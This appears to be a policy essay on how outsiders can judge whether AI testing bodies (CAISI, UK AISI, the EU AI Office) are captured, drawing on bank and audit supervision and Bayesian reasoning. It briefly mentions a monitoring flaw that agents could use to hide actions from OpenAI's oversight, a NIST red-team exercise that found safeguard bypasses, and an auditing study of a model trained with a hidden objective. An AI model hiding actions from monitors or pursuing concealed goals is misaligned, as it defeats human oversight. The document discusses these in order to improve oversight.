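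A binding request gets the overseer what it asks for, which may be less than it needs. An official can't request a document or a test without knowing it exists, whereas a cooperative engineer might mention it unprompted. The developer's lawyers will also answer only the question as written. The AI Office can go further and evaluate a model directly, but only under the conditions described earlier, and by then the relationship has probably turned adversarial. The institute in London has no such powers, yet it was testing GPT-6 Astra before release in the same weeks that the AI Office was sending its first letters.

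The European system also hasn't yet tested the effect of publishing, because the AI Office's first requests for information are too recent. The Act lets the office collect information without requiring it to publish its conclusions. If the office keeps the answers to itself, it will have compulsory access but little public accountability. If it publishes its conclusions, the quality of later answers will show whether companies retaliate by complying as narrowly as the law allows.

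The EU's legal powers don't help every European body get access. The AI Office can demand it when enforcing the Act, but ENISA has to request it. The agency spent months negotiating for Mythos 5, and according to Bloomberg it still lacked Mythos 5.1 when it began testing in September.

Some people in Britain want to move towards compulsory access and testing. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI regulation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, had argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

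A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company that wanted British customers could then no longer punish the institute for publishing by withholding its models. The law would be harder to enforce against a company whose own government had asked it not to comply. Anthropic or OpenAI would then have to choose between offending the White House and losing the British market, and most of their customers are outside Britain.

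## Whether outsiders can tell captured oversight from effective oversight

A legal right to access determines what an overseer can see, but not what it does with that information. While findings stay private, the public has little evidence for telling a diligent overseer from a captured one. If a diligent overseer finds a serious fault and gets the developer to repair it privately, the public sees only that the model goes on sale. The public sees the same thing if a captured overseer ignores the fault or avoids looking for it.

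An agency can do real work and still look idle to outsiders. In October 2024 NIST ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never released the report, so outsiders could not have learned of the faults from its publications. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

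### How much silence reveals

By Bayes' theorem, an overseer's silence should raise the estimated chance that it has been captured only if a captured overseer is more likely than an effective one to stay silent.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that the overseer is captured. If the overseer would publish nothing whether it was captured or effective, its silence is not evidence either way. The outsider's estimate therefore stays at 30%, no matter how many reviews the overseer conducts.

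Now suppose the overseer publishes its serious findings. An effective overseer reports one in 30% of its reviews. A captured overseer reports one in only 5%, because it looks less hard or calls serious faults minor. After ten reviews without a finding, the chance of capture is

0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ ÷ (0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.70¹⁰) ≈ 0.90.

Here 0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ is the chance that the overseer is captured and reports nothing ten times, and 0.7 × 0.70¹⁰ is the chance that it is effective and reports nothing ten times.

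| What the public sees | Chance that the overseer is captured |
|---|---|
| Silence from an overseer that never publishes | 30% |
| One review without a finding | 37% |
| Five reviews without a finding | 66% |
| Ten reviews without a finding | 90% |
| A serious finding in the only review so far | 7% |

A single review with no reported faults is weak evidence of capture, since even an effective overseer has nothing to report 70% of the time. A published finding is much stronger evidence of effective oversight, because a captured overseer rarely publishes one. Even so, if the overseer reports a serious fault after ten reviews without one, the estimated probability of capture falls only from 90% to about 60%.

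The example also assumes that captured and effective overseers are equally likely to choose secrecy. If a captured overseer were twice as likely to choose it, that choice alone would raise the estimated chance of capture from 30% to 46%. This reasoning is hard to apply to CAISI, because press reports attribute its silence to White House officials and not to its own staff.

### When there is little to find

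An overseer may also be silent because the labs had no serious faults. The figures of 30% and 5% depend on how common faults are. Suppose half of all models have a serious fault, an effective overseer finds and reports 60% of those faults, and a captured one reports 10%. The effective overseer then reports a serious fault in 30% of its reviews (0.5 × 0.6), and the captured one in 5% (0.5 × 0.1). If faults are rarer, both figures fall, and most reviews by either overseer produce no serious finding.

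| Share of models with a serious fault | Chance of capture after ten silent reviews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 36% |

A published finding lowers the estimated probability of capture to about 7% in every row, because an effective overseer is six times as likely as a captured one to report a fault that exists, however common faults are. Outsiders can therefore interpret a finding without knowing the fault rate, but they need that rate to interpret the absence of a finding.

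In practice, outsiders have to estimate the fault rate and the chance of capture together. Suppose an outsider thinks the share of models with serious faults is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. After ten silent reviews, she should put the chance of capture at about 46% and the chance that faults are rare at about 80%. The most likely explanation, at about 52%, is an effective overseer with little to report.

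The public evidence suggests faults are fairly common. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. NIST's exercise turned up 139 weaknesses in two days. But reviews that find faults get more attention than reviews that don't, and many ways around a safeguard are too minor to count as serious faults.

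This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, because the centre never undertook to publish every serious finding. Its public record on American models would look the same whether it had found a dozen serious faults or none. Outsiders could learn much more if an overseer published a running count of its reviews and the serious faults it found, including reviews that found none. A redacted report could include this count.

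### What it takes to prove capture

Even an estimate of 90% is not proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare the problem to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father a few days before someone killed the father, detectives have good reason to investigate the son, but the quarrel alone wouldn't justify a conviction. Carpenter and Moss think people who write about regulation often conclude that capture has occurred from evidence that justifies only suspicion.

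Their definition of capture implies a higher standard, which Carpenter develops in his own chapter of the book. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. offer a model of the public interest that critics could in principle show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

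Hardly any accusation of capture meets this standard. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, the closest American case, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They point out that an agency's decisions can match an industry's wishes without capture, for instance because the public and the industry want the same thing. A developer and its customers both benefit when testers quickly clear a sound model.

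Secrecy affects each part of the standard differently. Outsiders can build a model of the public interest without any secret material if a law defines what the overseer is for. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes that Congress has passed and courts have upheld could serve as the measure of the public interest. The EU's AI Act gives Europeans such a measure. CAISI has no statute of its own and the White House has kept its review framework secret, so anyone alleging capture in the United States would first have to argue about what a good review is.

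Secrecy makes the shift in policy the hardest part of capture to prove, because an accuser needs to know how the overseer treated similar faults at different times. For example, testers might have insisted on a repair in 2025 when a safeguard failed in one attempt out of ten, then accepted the same failure rate a year later. Outsiders can't show this if the failure rates and the pass mark are both private. Engstrom (2013) adds that anyone claiming capture also has the difficult task of establishing what policy would have served the public interest. Published findings would at least give that argument some facts to start from.

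Publishing the findings would do little to establish the industry's actions and intent. That evidence is in emails, meeting notes and conversations about jobs, and American agencies can often withhold such records under FOIA's exemptions. Some lobbying and political donations are public, but Carpenter and Moss don't accept motive as proof of capture. They cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating his industry. Olney expected the new Interstate Commerce Commission to adopt the railways' views as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer predicted. A leaked message in which an AI lobbyist boasted about friendly officials would have the same weakness.

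A person with every finding might show that oversight had failed, but not that the industry caused the failure. That is often enough for public accountability, because legislators can order an agency to follow up on serious faults without knowing why it stopped doing so. They do need to know the cause to keep it from happening again.

Carpenter and Moss concede that the standard may also miss real capture, but they believe false accusations are the more common error. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that people who don't get what they want are more likely to call the process captured. An AI company that loses a dispute with testers may well accuse them of serving its rivals, but the accusation alone is weak evidence of capture.

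### The signs outsiders could use

Outsiders who can't prove capture can still look for evidence that makes it more or less likely. The table ranks seven signs, weighing how informative each one is against how much secret material must be disclosed. The order is a judgement, and a reader who values early warning over certainty would rank launch delays higher.

| Sign | How much it reveals | What has to become public |
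|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | A great deal | A score, with no details of any product on sale |
| A second inspector's results | A great deal | The number of faults that each inspector found, and how many they both found |
| Faults exposed later | A great deal, but only after something goes wrong | Whether the overseer knew, and when |
| Adverse findings | A fair amount, if they concern a company the overseer depends on | The finding, without the attack method |
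| Agreement with independent testers | A little | Both conclusions, and the conditions under which the testers worked |
| Releases delayed or changed | A little | Nothing secret |
| Staff moving to industry | Very little | Nothing secret |

An inspector can test an overseer by planting a flaw in a system and checking whether the overseer finds and reports it. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how its investigators had used a bogus company to get a licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar test on an AI model in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only query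 the model from outside.

An inspector who plants faults knows they are there, which removes the doubt about the fault rate. Under the earlier assumption, an effective overseer reports 60% of faults and a captured one reports 10%. If an inspector plants five faults, the chance of capture rises from 30% to 96% if the overseer reports none, and falls to about 1% if the overseer reports three. Officials could publish how many planted faults the overseer reported without revealing anything about a real product.

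The test doesn't work if the overseer knows which faults are fake. An inspector would probably need the developer's help to plant one in a realistic setting, and a developer on good terms with the overseer might pass on a hint. The overseer would then score well and could go on ignoring real faults. The inspector can reduce this risk by telling only one or two people at the company. The inspector also has to wait to see whether the overseer insists on a repair, since a captured overseer may find the fault easily but not push for a fix. A poor score might mean that the overseer has too little access rather than that it is captured, as with the team that could only query Anthropic's model.

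A second inspector can examine the same models or the same overseer's work. Government inspectors had already reported repeatedly that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate when two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. *Regulatory Markets (2023)*, a paper on using private regulators for AI, also describes that oversight as grossly underfunded. An underfunded overseer can miss the same faults as a captured one, so a second inspector may show that oversight is failing without showing why. If CAISI missed faults, its small budget could also be the reason.

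When two inspectors work separately, outsiders can also estimate how many faults both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the overseer's confidential file lists six serious faults in a group of models, the second inspector finds eight, and four faults appear on both lists. The overseer found half of the second inspector's eight, which are a rough sample of all the faults, so it found roughly half of the total. The total is then about 12 (6 × 8 ÷ 4), of which the overseer missed about six and both inspectors missed about two. The true total is probably higher, because both inspectors are more likely to find the easy faults. Outsiders need only the three counts to make this estimate.

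An overseer can manipulate this comparison by reading the second inspector's list before finalising its own, or by getting a friendly body appointed as the second inspector. Agreement between the inspectors is also less reassuring if both depend on the goodwill of the same few developers, as CAISI and UK AISI do, than if they have separate sources of access and money.

After an accident or leak exposes a fault, outsiders can also ask whether the overseer had known about it, as bank supervisors do in their reviews after some bank failures. The answer reveals little confidential information because the fault is already public. An overseer that knew and pressed for a repair the developer refused was diligent but lacked power, while one that knew and did not pursue it is more likely to have been captured.

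If the overseer didn't know about a problem, it may not have had the access needed to find it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the ones behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An honest government tester who received only finished models could have missed them.

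This sign is available only after something has gone wrong and someone has exposed the fault. An overseer that expects to be asked what it knew may stop writing its worries down. Or it may record a vague warning about every model, so that it can always claim to have known. Dated records that describe specific faults would make that harder, provided someone independent can inspect them.

Adverse findings rank lower because the overseer chooses which ones to publish. UK AISI's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence of independence, since the institute needs both companies to keep sending it models. CAISI's criticisms of Chinese models are much weaker evidence, because an agency captured by American developers would publish those too, perhaps more readily.

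A captured overseer could also publish a few harmless findings about American companies, such as minor faults or ones the developer has already fixed. If such an overseer reported a fault in 20% of its reviews and passed it off as serious, a single published finding would lower the estimated chance of capture only to 22%, compared with 7% in the original example. Outsiders can guard against this by checking whether the company lost anything because of a finding.

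Agreement between the government and independent testers is reassuring only if the testers could have reached a different conclusion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the four outside teams assessing its systems and choose which staff they spoke to. If OpenAI shows officials and outside testers the same selected material, they may agree because they all missed the same fault. Using the same methods can also lead them to miss the same fault. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only an agent's final result and would miss a serious mistake along the way.

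Testers can help readers judge such agreement by explaining the conditions they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what the group would assess in its six-week project, what it expected to publish and what conditions its staff would face. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project and states that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms let OpenAI redact confidential evidence but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had weaker rights in their summer pilot, where they could publish only a summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

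Disagreement between officials and independent testers is more revealing. If an independent tester with limited access finds a serious fault in a model that the government has cleared, someone should ask the officials what they found in their own review. People can only ask this if officials disclose which models they have cleared.

Anyone can see when a company delays or changes a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the June export controls on two of Anthropic's models unprecedented, and the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These steps suggest that the government doesn't always do what developers want, but they don't show that its testing was good.

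A company and a friendly overseer could stage a delay, for example by claiming that a review caused a postponement the company had already planned. The absence of delays is just as hard to interpret, because an effective overseer that starts testing early may get every fault fixed before the company announces a launch date.

Staff moves are the easiest sign to follow and the least informative. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who left for a company she regulated just over a year after a series of decisions that favoured the industry. They call capture plausible in that case but not proven. Few people can test frontier models well, so AI companies have reason to recruit the government's best testers whether or not those testers went easy on them. Suppose that 30% of overseers are captured, and that 60% of captured overseers and 50% of effective ones lose senior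 staff to the industry. Such a departure would then raise the chance that an overseer is captured from 30% to only 34%. Companies can also hide the connection by hiring former officials through a consultancy or an investor.

Moves from labs into government are no easier to interpret. Collin Burns, who ran CAISI for a few days in April, lost his job after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Someone worried about capture could see his removal as a sensible precaution. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the commerce secretary about the centre, reported a widespread belief that Burns was removed because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

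### Capture by industry and control by politicians

Politicians can improperly influence an overseer as easily as companies can, and Burns's removal is an example. *Frontier AI Regulation (2023)*, a proposal for rules on the most capable models, warned that regulators who rely on companies for expertise may come to favour them, and that politicians with narrow interests may abuse the power to restrict a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance (2026)* calls the political danger the inverse of capture and notes that AI governance proposals rarely confront it. A powerful overseer could, for instance, retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour. With either kind of influence, the public may see only a missing report or a sudden departure.

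The pause in CAISI's publications looks more like political control than industry capture. While officials were telling the centre to stop, OpenAI and other companies were talking to the administration about preserving the centre's power, which suggests they did not want a weaker tester, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had the centre take down an announcement about its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

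But the same story reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment. Many developers would agree with him, and he may have sincerely believed it. Carpenter and Moss use the term "cultural capture" for officials who absorb an industry's way of thinking, and they count it as capture only if firms set out to shape that thinking for their own benefit. Outsiders would need access to private conversations to know whether firms had done so. A company might also ask politicians to act against a rival, and political control would then be the means of capture.

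Politics may also have kept the NIST exercise unpublished. One participant suspected that officials had suppressed the report because they objected to topics related to diversity. A former NIST employee told *WIRED* that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden.

Comparing how an overseer treats different companies offers the best chance of telling industry capture from political control. An overseer captured by the industry as a whole would be lenient with every large developer, while one under political control would treat companies differently depending on their standing with the government.

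| Sign | Capture by the industry | Control by politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings | Rare for any large domestic developer | More common for companies out of favour |
| Releases delayed or changed | Rare | Fall mainly on companies out of favour |
| Staff | Leave for the companies they examined | Lose their posts after political disputes |
| Planted faults | The overseer finds the fault and doesn't press for a repair | The overseer reports the fault and its superiors bury the report |

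In June 2026 Anthropic faced binding export controls, while OpenAI received a request. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether that difference reflects the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, a worse fault in Anthropic's models, or OpenAI's willingness to comply without an order.

An overseer captured by a single company would spare that company and treat its rivals harshly, which could be mistaken for political favouritism. Planted faults are more useful for telling the two apart, because the inspector can follow each report and see who stopped it.

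The remedies also differ. A waiting period before officials can take industry jobs would not stop the White House from suppressing a report. A director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish would be harder for politicians to silence, but would still depend on the companies wherever testing is voluntary. Bringing CAISI's staff closer to the White House could reduce developers' influence over them but increase the administration's.

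## What banking and audit supervision show about secrecy and capture

AI testing is too new for anyone to know how often confidential findings lead to fixes. American bank examiners and audit inspectors have worked on similar terms for decades. The law gives them deep access and keeps many of their conclusions private, but bank failures, leaks and changes in the law have made some public.

### What bank examiners keep secret

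Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, systems and internal papers, and they have offices inside some major banks. They score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to find cash quickly) and sensitivity to market risk. They also send the bank written criticisms that it has to correct.

Scores and findings count as confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes this information as the examination records and correspondence that the bank examination privilege protects. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026) also includes non-public enforcement actions and a bank's own internal documents about supervisory matters.

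This secrecy binds banks as well as examiners. A bank can't publish its own score, even a good one, and its staff risk criminal penalties if they share it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). AI developers seem to have more freedom, since they already choose which government test results to mention when they launch a model.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

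The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks after the bank failed. At the time of the failure, the bank had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings, roughly three times as many as comparable banks. Examiners had been raising some of the relevant problems for years.

| When | What examiners found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | Weak management of interest-rate risk | Gave written or spoken advice, but issued no formal finding |
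| November 2021 | Basic gaps in how the bank managed its liquidity | Issued six findings, but left its liquidity score at 1 until August 2022 |
| May 2022 | A risk-management programme that was "not effective" | Issued three findings and lowered the management score in August, in the first downgrade since 2017 |
| From July 2022 | The bank kept failing its own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a regulation |
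| November 2022 | Unreliable estimates of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade, but the bank failed first |

Supervisors also spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement and had not delivered it when the bank failed. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

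Examiners had missed some things, but their deep access had taught them enough to demand changes, and they had the legal power to do so. In a covering letter for the Federal Reserve (2023), Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The review attributed this to a culture in which staff sought consensus and kept collecting evidence. It also found that staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, and that scheduled supervision hours for the bank had fallen by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. It found no unethical behaviour by supervisors.

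The review did not list secrecy as a cause, but secrecy hid the supervisors' inaction. Investors could see the losses on the bank's securities in its accounts, but they could not learn that examiners had called its risk management ineffective, or ask why the findings kept accumulating without consequences.

Defenders of the secrecy rule would reply that publishing the findings in 2022 would have started the run sooner, which is quite likely, since most deposits were above the federal insurance limit. An earlier run might have cost less, because the losses were still growing, but nobody can know.

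### Reviews after a failure

The Fed chose to publish its review, along with more than two dozen documents containing confidential supervisory information, according to the California Credit Union League. The law also required a separate report. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must report within six months on what went wrong and how the agency performed. Anyone can then request the report, and the agency can't cut passages from it by citing the FOIA exemptions for internal deliberations or bank examinations. Trade secrets and customers' names can stay private.

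Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific. The Fed's inspector general published its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* in September 2023, and the Fed's head of supervision replied that the report reinforced the results of the Fed's April review.

Congress set the conditions that require these reviews in advance, so officials who expect to look bad can't decide that a review is unnecessary. But the reviews cover only banks that failed. If examiners privately persuaded a hundred other banks to fix similar faults, those successes would not appear in any review. The published record therefore probably makes confidential supervision look worse than it is.

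The Silicon Valley Bank case also shows why it matters who picks the reviewer and what reaches the public. In 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct a new review because the first was internal, rushed and limited in scope, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. On 18 September Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, outlined the preliminary findings. She said supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act promptly, partly because of a "culture of risk aversion", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

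The two reviews agree that supervisors were slow but differ on the role of policy. The 2023 review found that looser rules after a 2018 law, and a less assertive approach under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had impeded supervision. Bowman said that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delays. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the 2023 review found no formal policy telling staff to be lenient, only a shift in expectations that staff reported.

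Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to "rewrite history". In a letter to Bowman, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already alleged that Starling had a significant conflict of interest, and Warren pointed to its connections to Quarles. Several former Fed employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman spoke, so readers had to rely on her summary of the 2026 conclusions, whereas they could compare the 2023 conclusions with the documents published alongside them.

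### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, Bill Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study how the New York Fed supervised banks. A number of the staff Beim interviewed for his 2009 report thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

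The quotation is one person's opinion and wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which requires evidence that the industry intended and caused the shift. But Beim's evidence is better than the evidence for most accusations of capture, because several insiders described the same habit in their own institution.

His findings also complicate the argument that secrecy protects candour. Examiners who worked inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed that "a non-confrontational style" helped, according to Bloomberg's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. The trust that made bankers more open may also have made examiners less willing to press them. A government AI tester who depends on a lab's engineers for explanations could become similarly reluctant to press them.

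Beim found that secrecy did harm inside the New York Fed too. According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another reprint of the ProPublica article, managers and layers of vetting weakened findings, and excessive secrecy gave power to gatekeepers who used it to protect the banks they supervised. UK AISI's need-to-know groups protect developers' secrets, but they could also let one manager suppress a finding without colleagues noticing.

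Examiners told Beim it was demoralising when managers failed to support them after a bank complained, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). More recently, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* cites reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. Examiners who wanted to confirm or deny these allegations would have to do so without disclosing what they had found at the banks.

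The public learned of Beim's findings in 2010, according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture*. More evidence came from a breach of the rules, when Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations that ProPublica used in its article. The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

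### What changed when enforcement orders became public

The best statistical evidence on publicity comes from a change in American law. After hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, which required regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders against banks. Regulators had generally kept these orders private, and they continued to keep scores and examination reports secret.

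*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares regulators' orders from before and after the change to public disclosure. Once the orders were public, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see. The orders also grew longer and more complex, with more boilerplate.

These results help to settle whether publicity makes overseers more careful or more timid. Banking regulators became quicker to act, so the fear that they would avoid awkward verdicts looks mistaken in this case, though the worry about boilerplate was justified. They also shifted towards visible signs of trouble, perhaps because orders based on these are easier to explain and defend in public. That shift should concern anyone who wants overseers to have deep access, since the purpose of such access is to find problems that outsiders can't see.

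A before-and-after comparison is weakened by other changes that happened at the same time. The savings-and-loan crisis alone could have produced more orders, and the 1989 law also gave regulators heavier penalties. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for the effects of the crisis, and their results held up. They also found that regulators acted sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. Concern about public opinion explains that pattern more readily than a national crisis or a new penalty does.

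Uninsured deposits also fell at banks under published orders, especially those that appeared in the news. Capital and asset quality improved, but banks that failed did so faster. This partly supports the old fear that disclosure can set off a run. It could also mean that depositors were right to leave weak banks, and that regulators closed them before losses grew.

Publishing an order against a bank doesn't guarantee that the bank will fix its problems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, placed United Fidelity Bank under a formal order in 2023 over its governance, lending, liquidity and other problems. The bank failed in November 2026, costing the insurance fund an estimated $1.83 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Biggest US Bank Failure in Over Two Years* (2026).

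A regulator can also avoid publicity by using a less formal tool. The agreement the Fed was drafting for Silicon Valley Bank was informal, so the 1989 law wouldn't have made it public even if the Fed had delivered it.

### The audit regulator's 12-month rule

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Part I of each inspection report, which the board publishes immediately, describes faults in particular audits without naming the companies audited. Part II criticises the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should prevent faulty audits.

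PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the law bars the board from publishing those criticisms unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. A firm can therefore keep them secret by fixing the problems. On 1 September 2026, the board released further portions of two older reports because the firms had not fixed the problems in time (PCAOB, 2026).

A firm can get much more than the promised 12 months of secrecy. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from a report dated May 2008. It was the board's first such disclosure about one of the four largest firms. Deciding whether a firm's fixes are good enough takes time, and the public waited more than three years for these criticisms.

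In "PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation" (2014), the accounting scholar Albert Nagy found that firms that missed the deadline lost significant market share after the criticisms were published. This suggests that clients pay attention and that firms have a commercial reason to fix problems. The firms were mostly small, however, and clients of the four largest have few alternatives.

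Giving inspectors access appears to help even while much of what they find stays private. Some countries have refused to let American inspectors examine local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. "Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?" (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors open to inspection with auditors that were not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that refuse inspections differ in other ways, so access may not explain the whole gap.

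Under the rule, outsiders cannot tell why a report has no published criticisms. The inspectors may have found no problems, the firm may have fixed the problems they found, or the board may have been too easily satisfied. The board warns readers not to infer anything about quality control from the faulty audits in Part I.

### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would check

Conditional secrecy also gives firms a reason to cheat. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years KPMG staff got more lists, some from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG partners used the lists to recheck and improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived.

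KPMG reported the leak after an employee raised it in 2017. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator that oversees the PCAOB, fined the firm $50 million, partly because staff had also cheated on training exams.

The case supports keeping test plans secret, because a firm that knows them can prepare for the test without improving the rest of its work. It is also a reason to treat job moves as a more serious warning sign than the statistics alone would suggest, because the hope of a job helped to corrupt the inspections directly. A government AI tester who moves to a lab could bring test questions that would be just as useful to the lab.

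### Better results, or a tamer inspector

The PCAOB's latest reports on the six largest audit firms, published in August 2026, showed much better results. Inspectors had found serious faults in 18 of the 30 BDO audits they reviewed in the previous cycle, and the new report showed a big improvement, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the industry, concluded in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that firms were making meaningful progress.

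Another possible explanation is that oversight weakened. The Trump administration had cut the board's budget and changed its leadership, and Ellis (2026), in *It’s almost June*, reported that by mid-May the board hadn't published any inspection reports on Canadian firms that year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) considers whether the industry had dramatically improved or a deregulatory SEC had brought the inspector under its control. The post treats any answer as speculative because the board's internal processes aren't public.

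The PCAOB publishes a good deal, but outsiders still have trouble telling whether its oversight is captured or effective. Its reports show how many faults inspectors found but not how hard they looked. Figures on inspectors' hours per audit, or a second team's review of the same audits, could help outsiders judge.

The public may soon learn less from the board's inspections. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on a firm's overall system of quality control instead of faults in specific audits. That may be a better way to find the causes of those faults, but the law keeps criticisms of quality control private for at least a year. Unless the board changes its reports, inspectors would shift their attention from findings it publishes at once to findings it withholds.

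### Looser rules for banks, not for the public

Bank regulators also began to loosen their secrecy in 2026, though mostly for the benefit of banks. In January Bowman called the definition of confidential supervisory information vague and overbroad. She argued that the rules hindered banks from sharing fraud warnings and could shield abusive supervision. She was concerned that secrecy lets an overseer treat a company too harshly, whereas the usual worry about capture is that the overseer will be too lenient.

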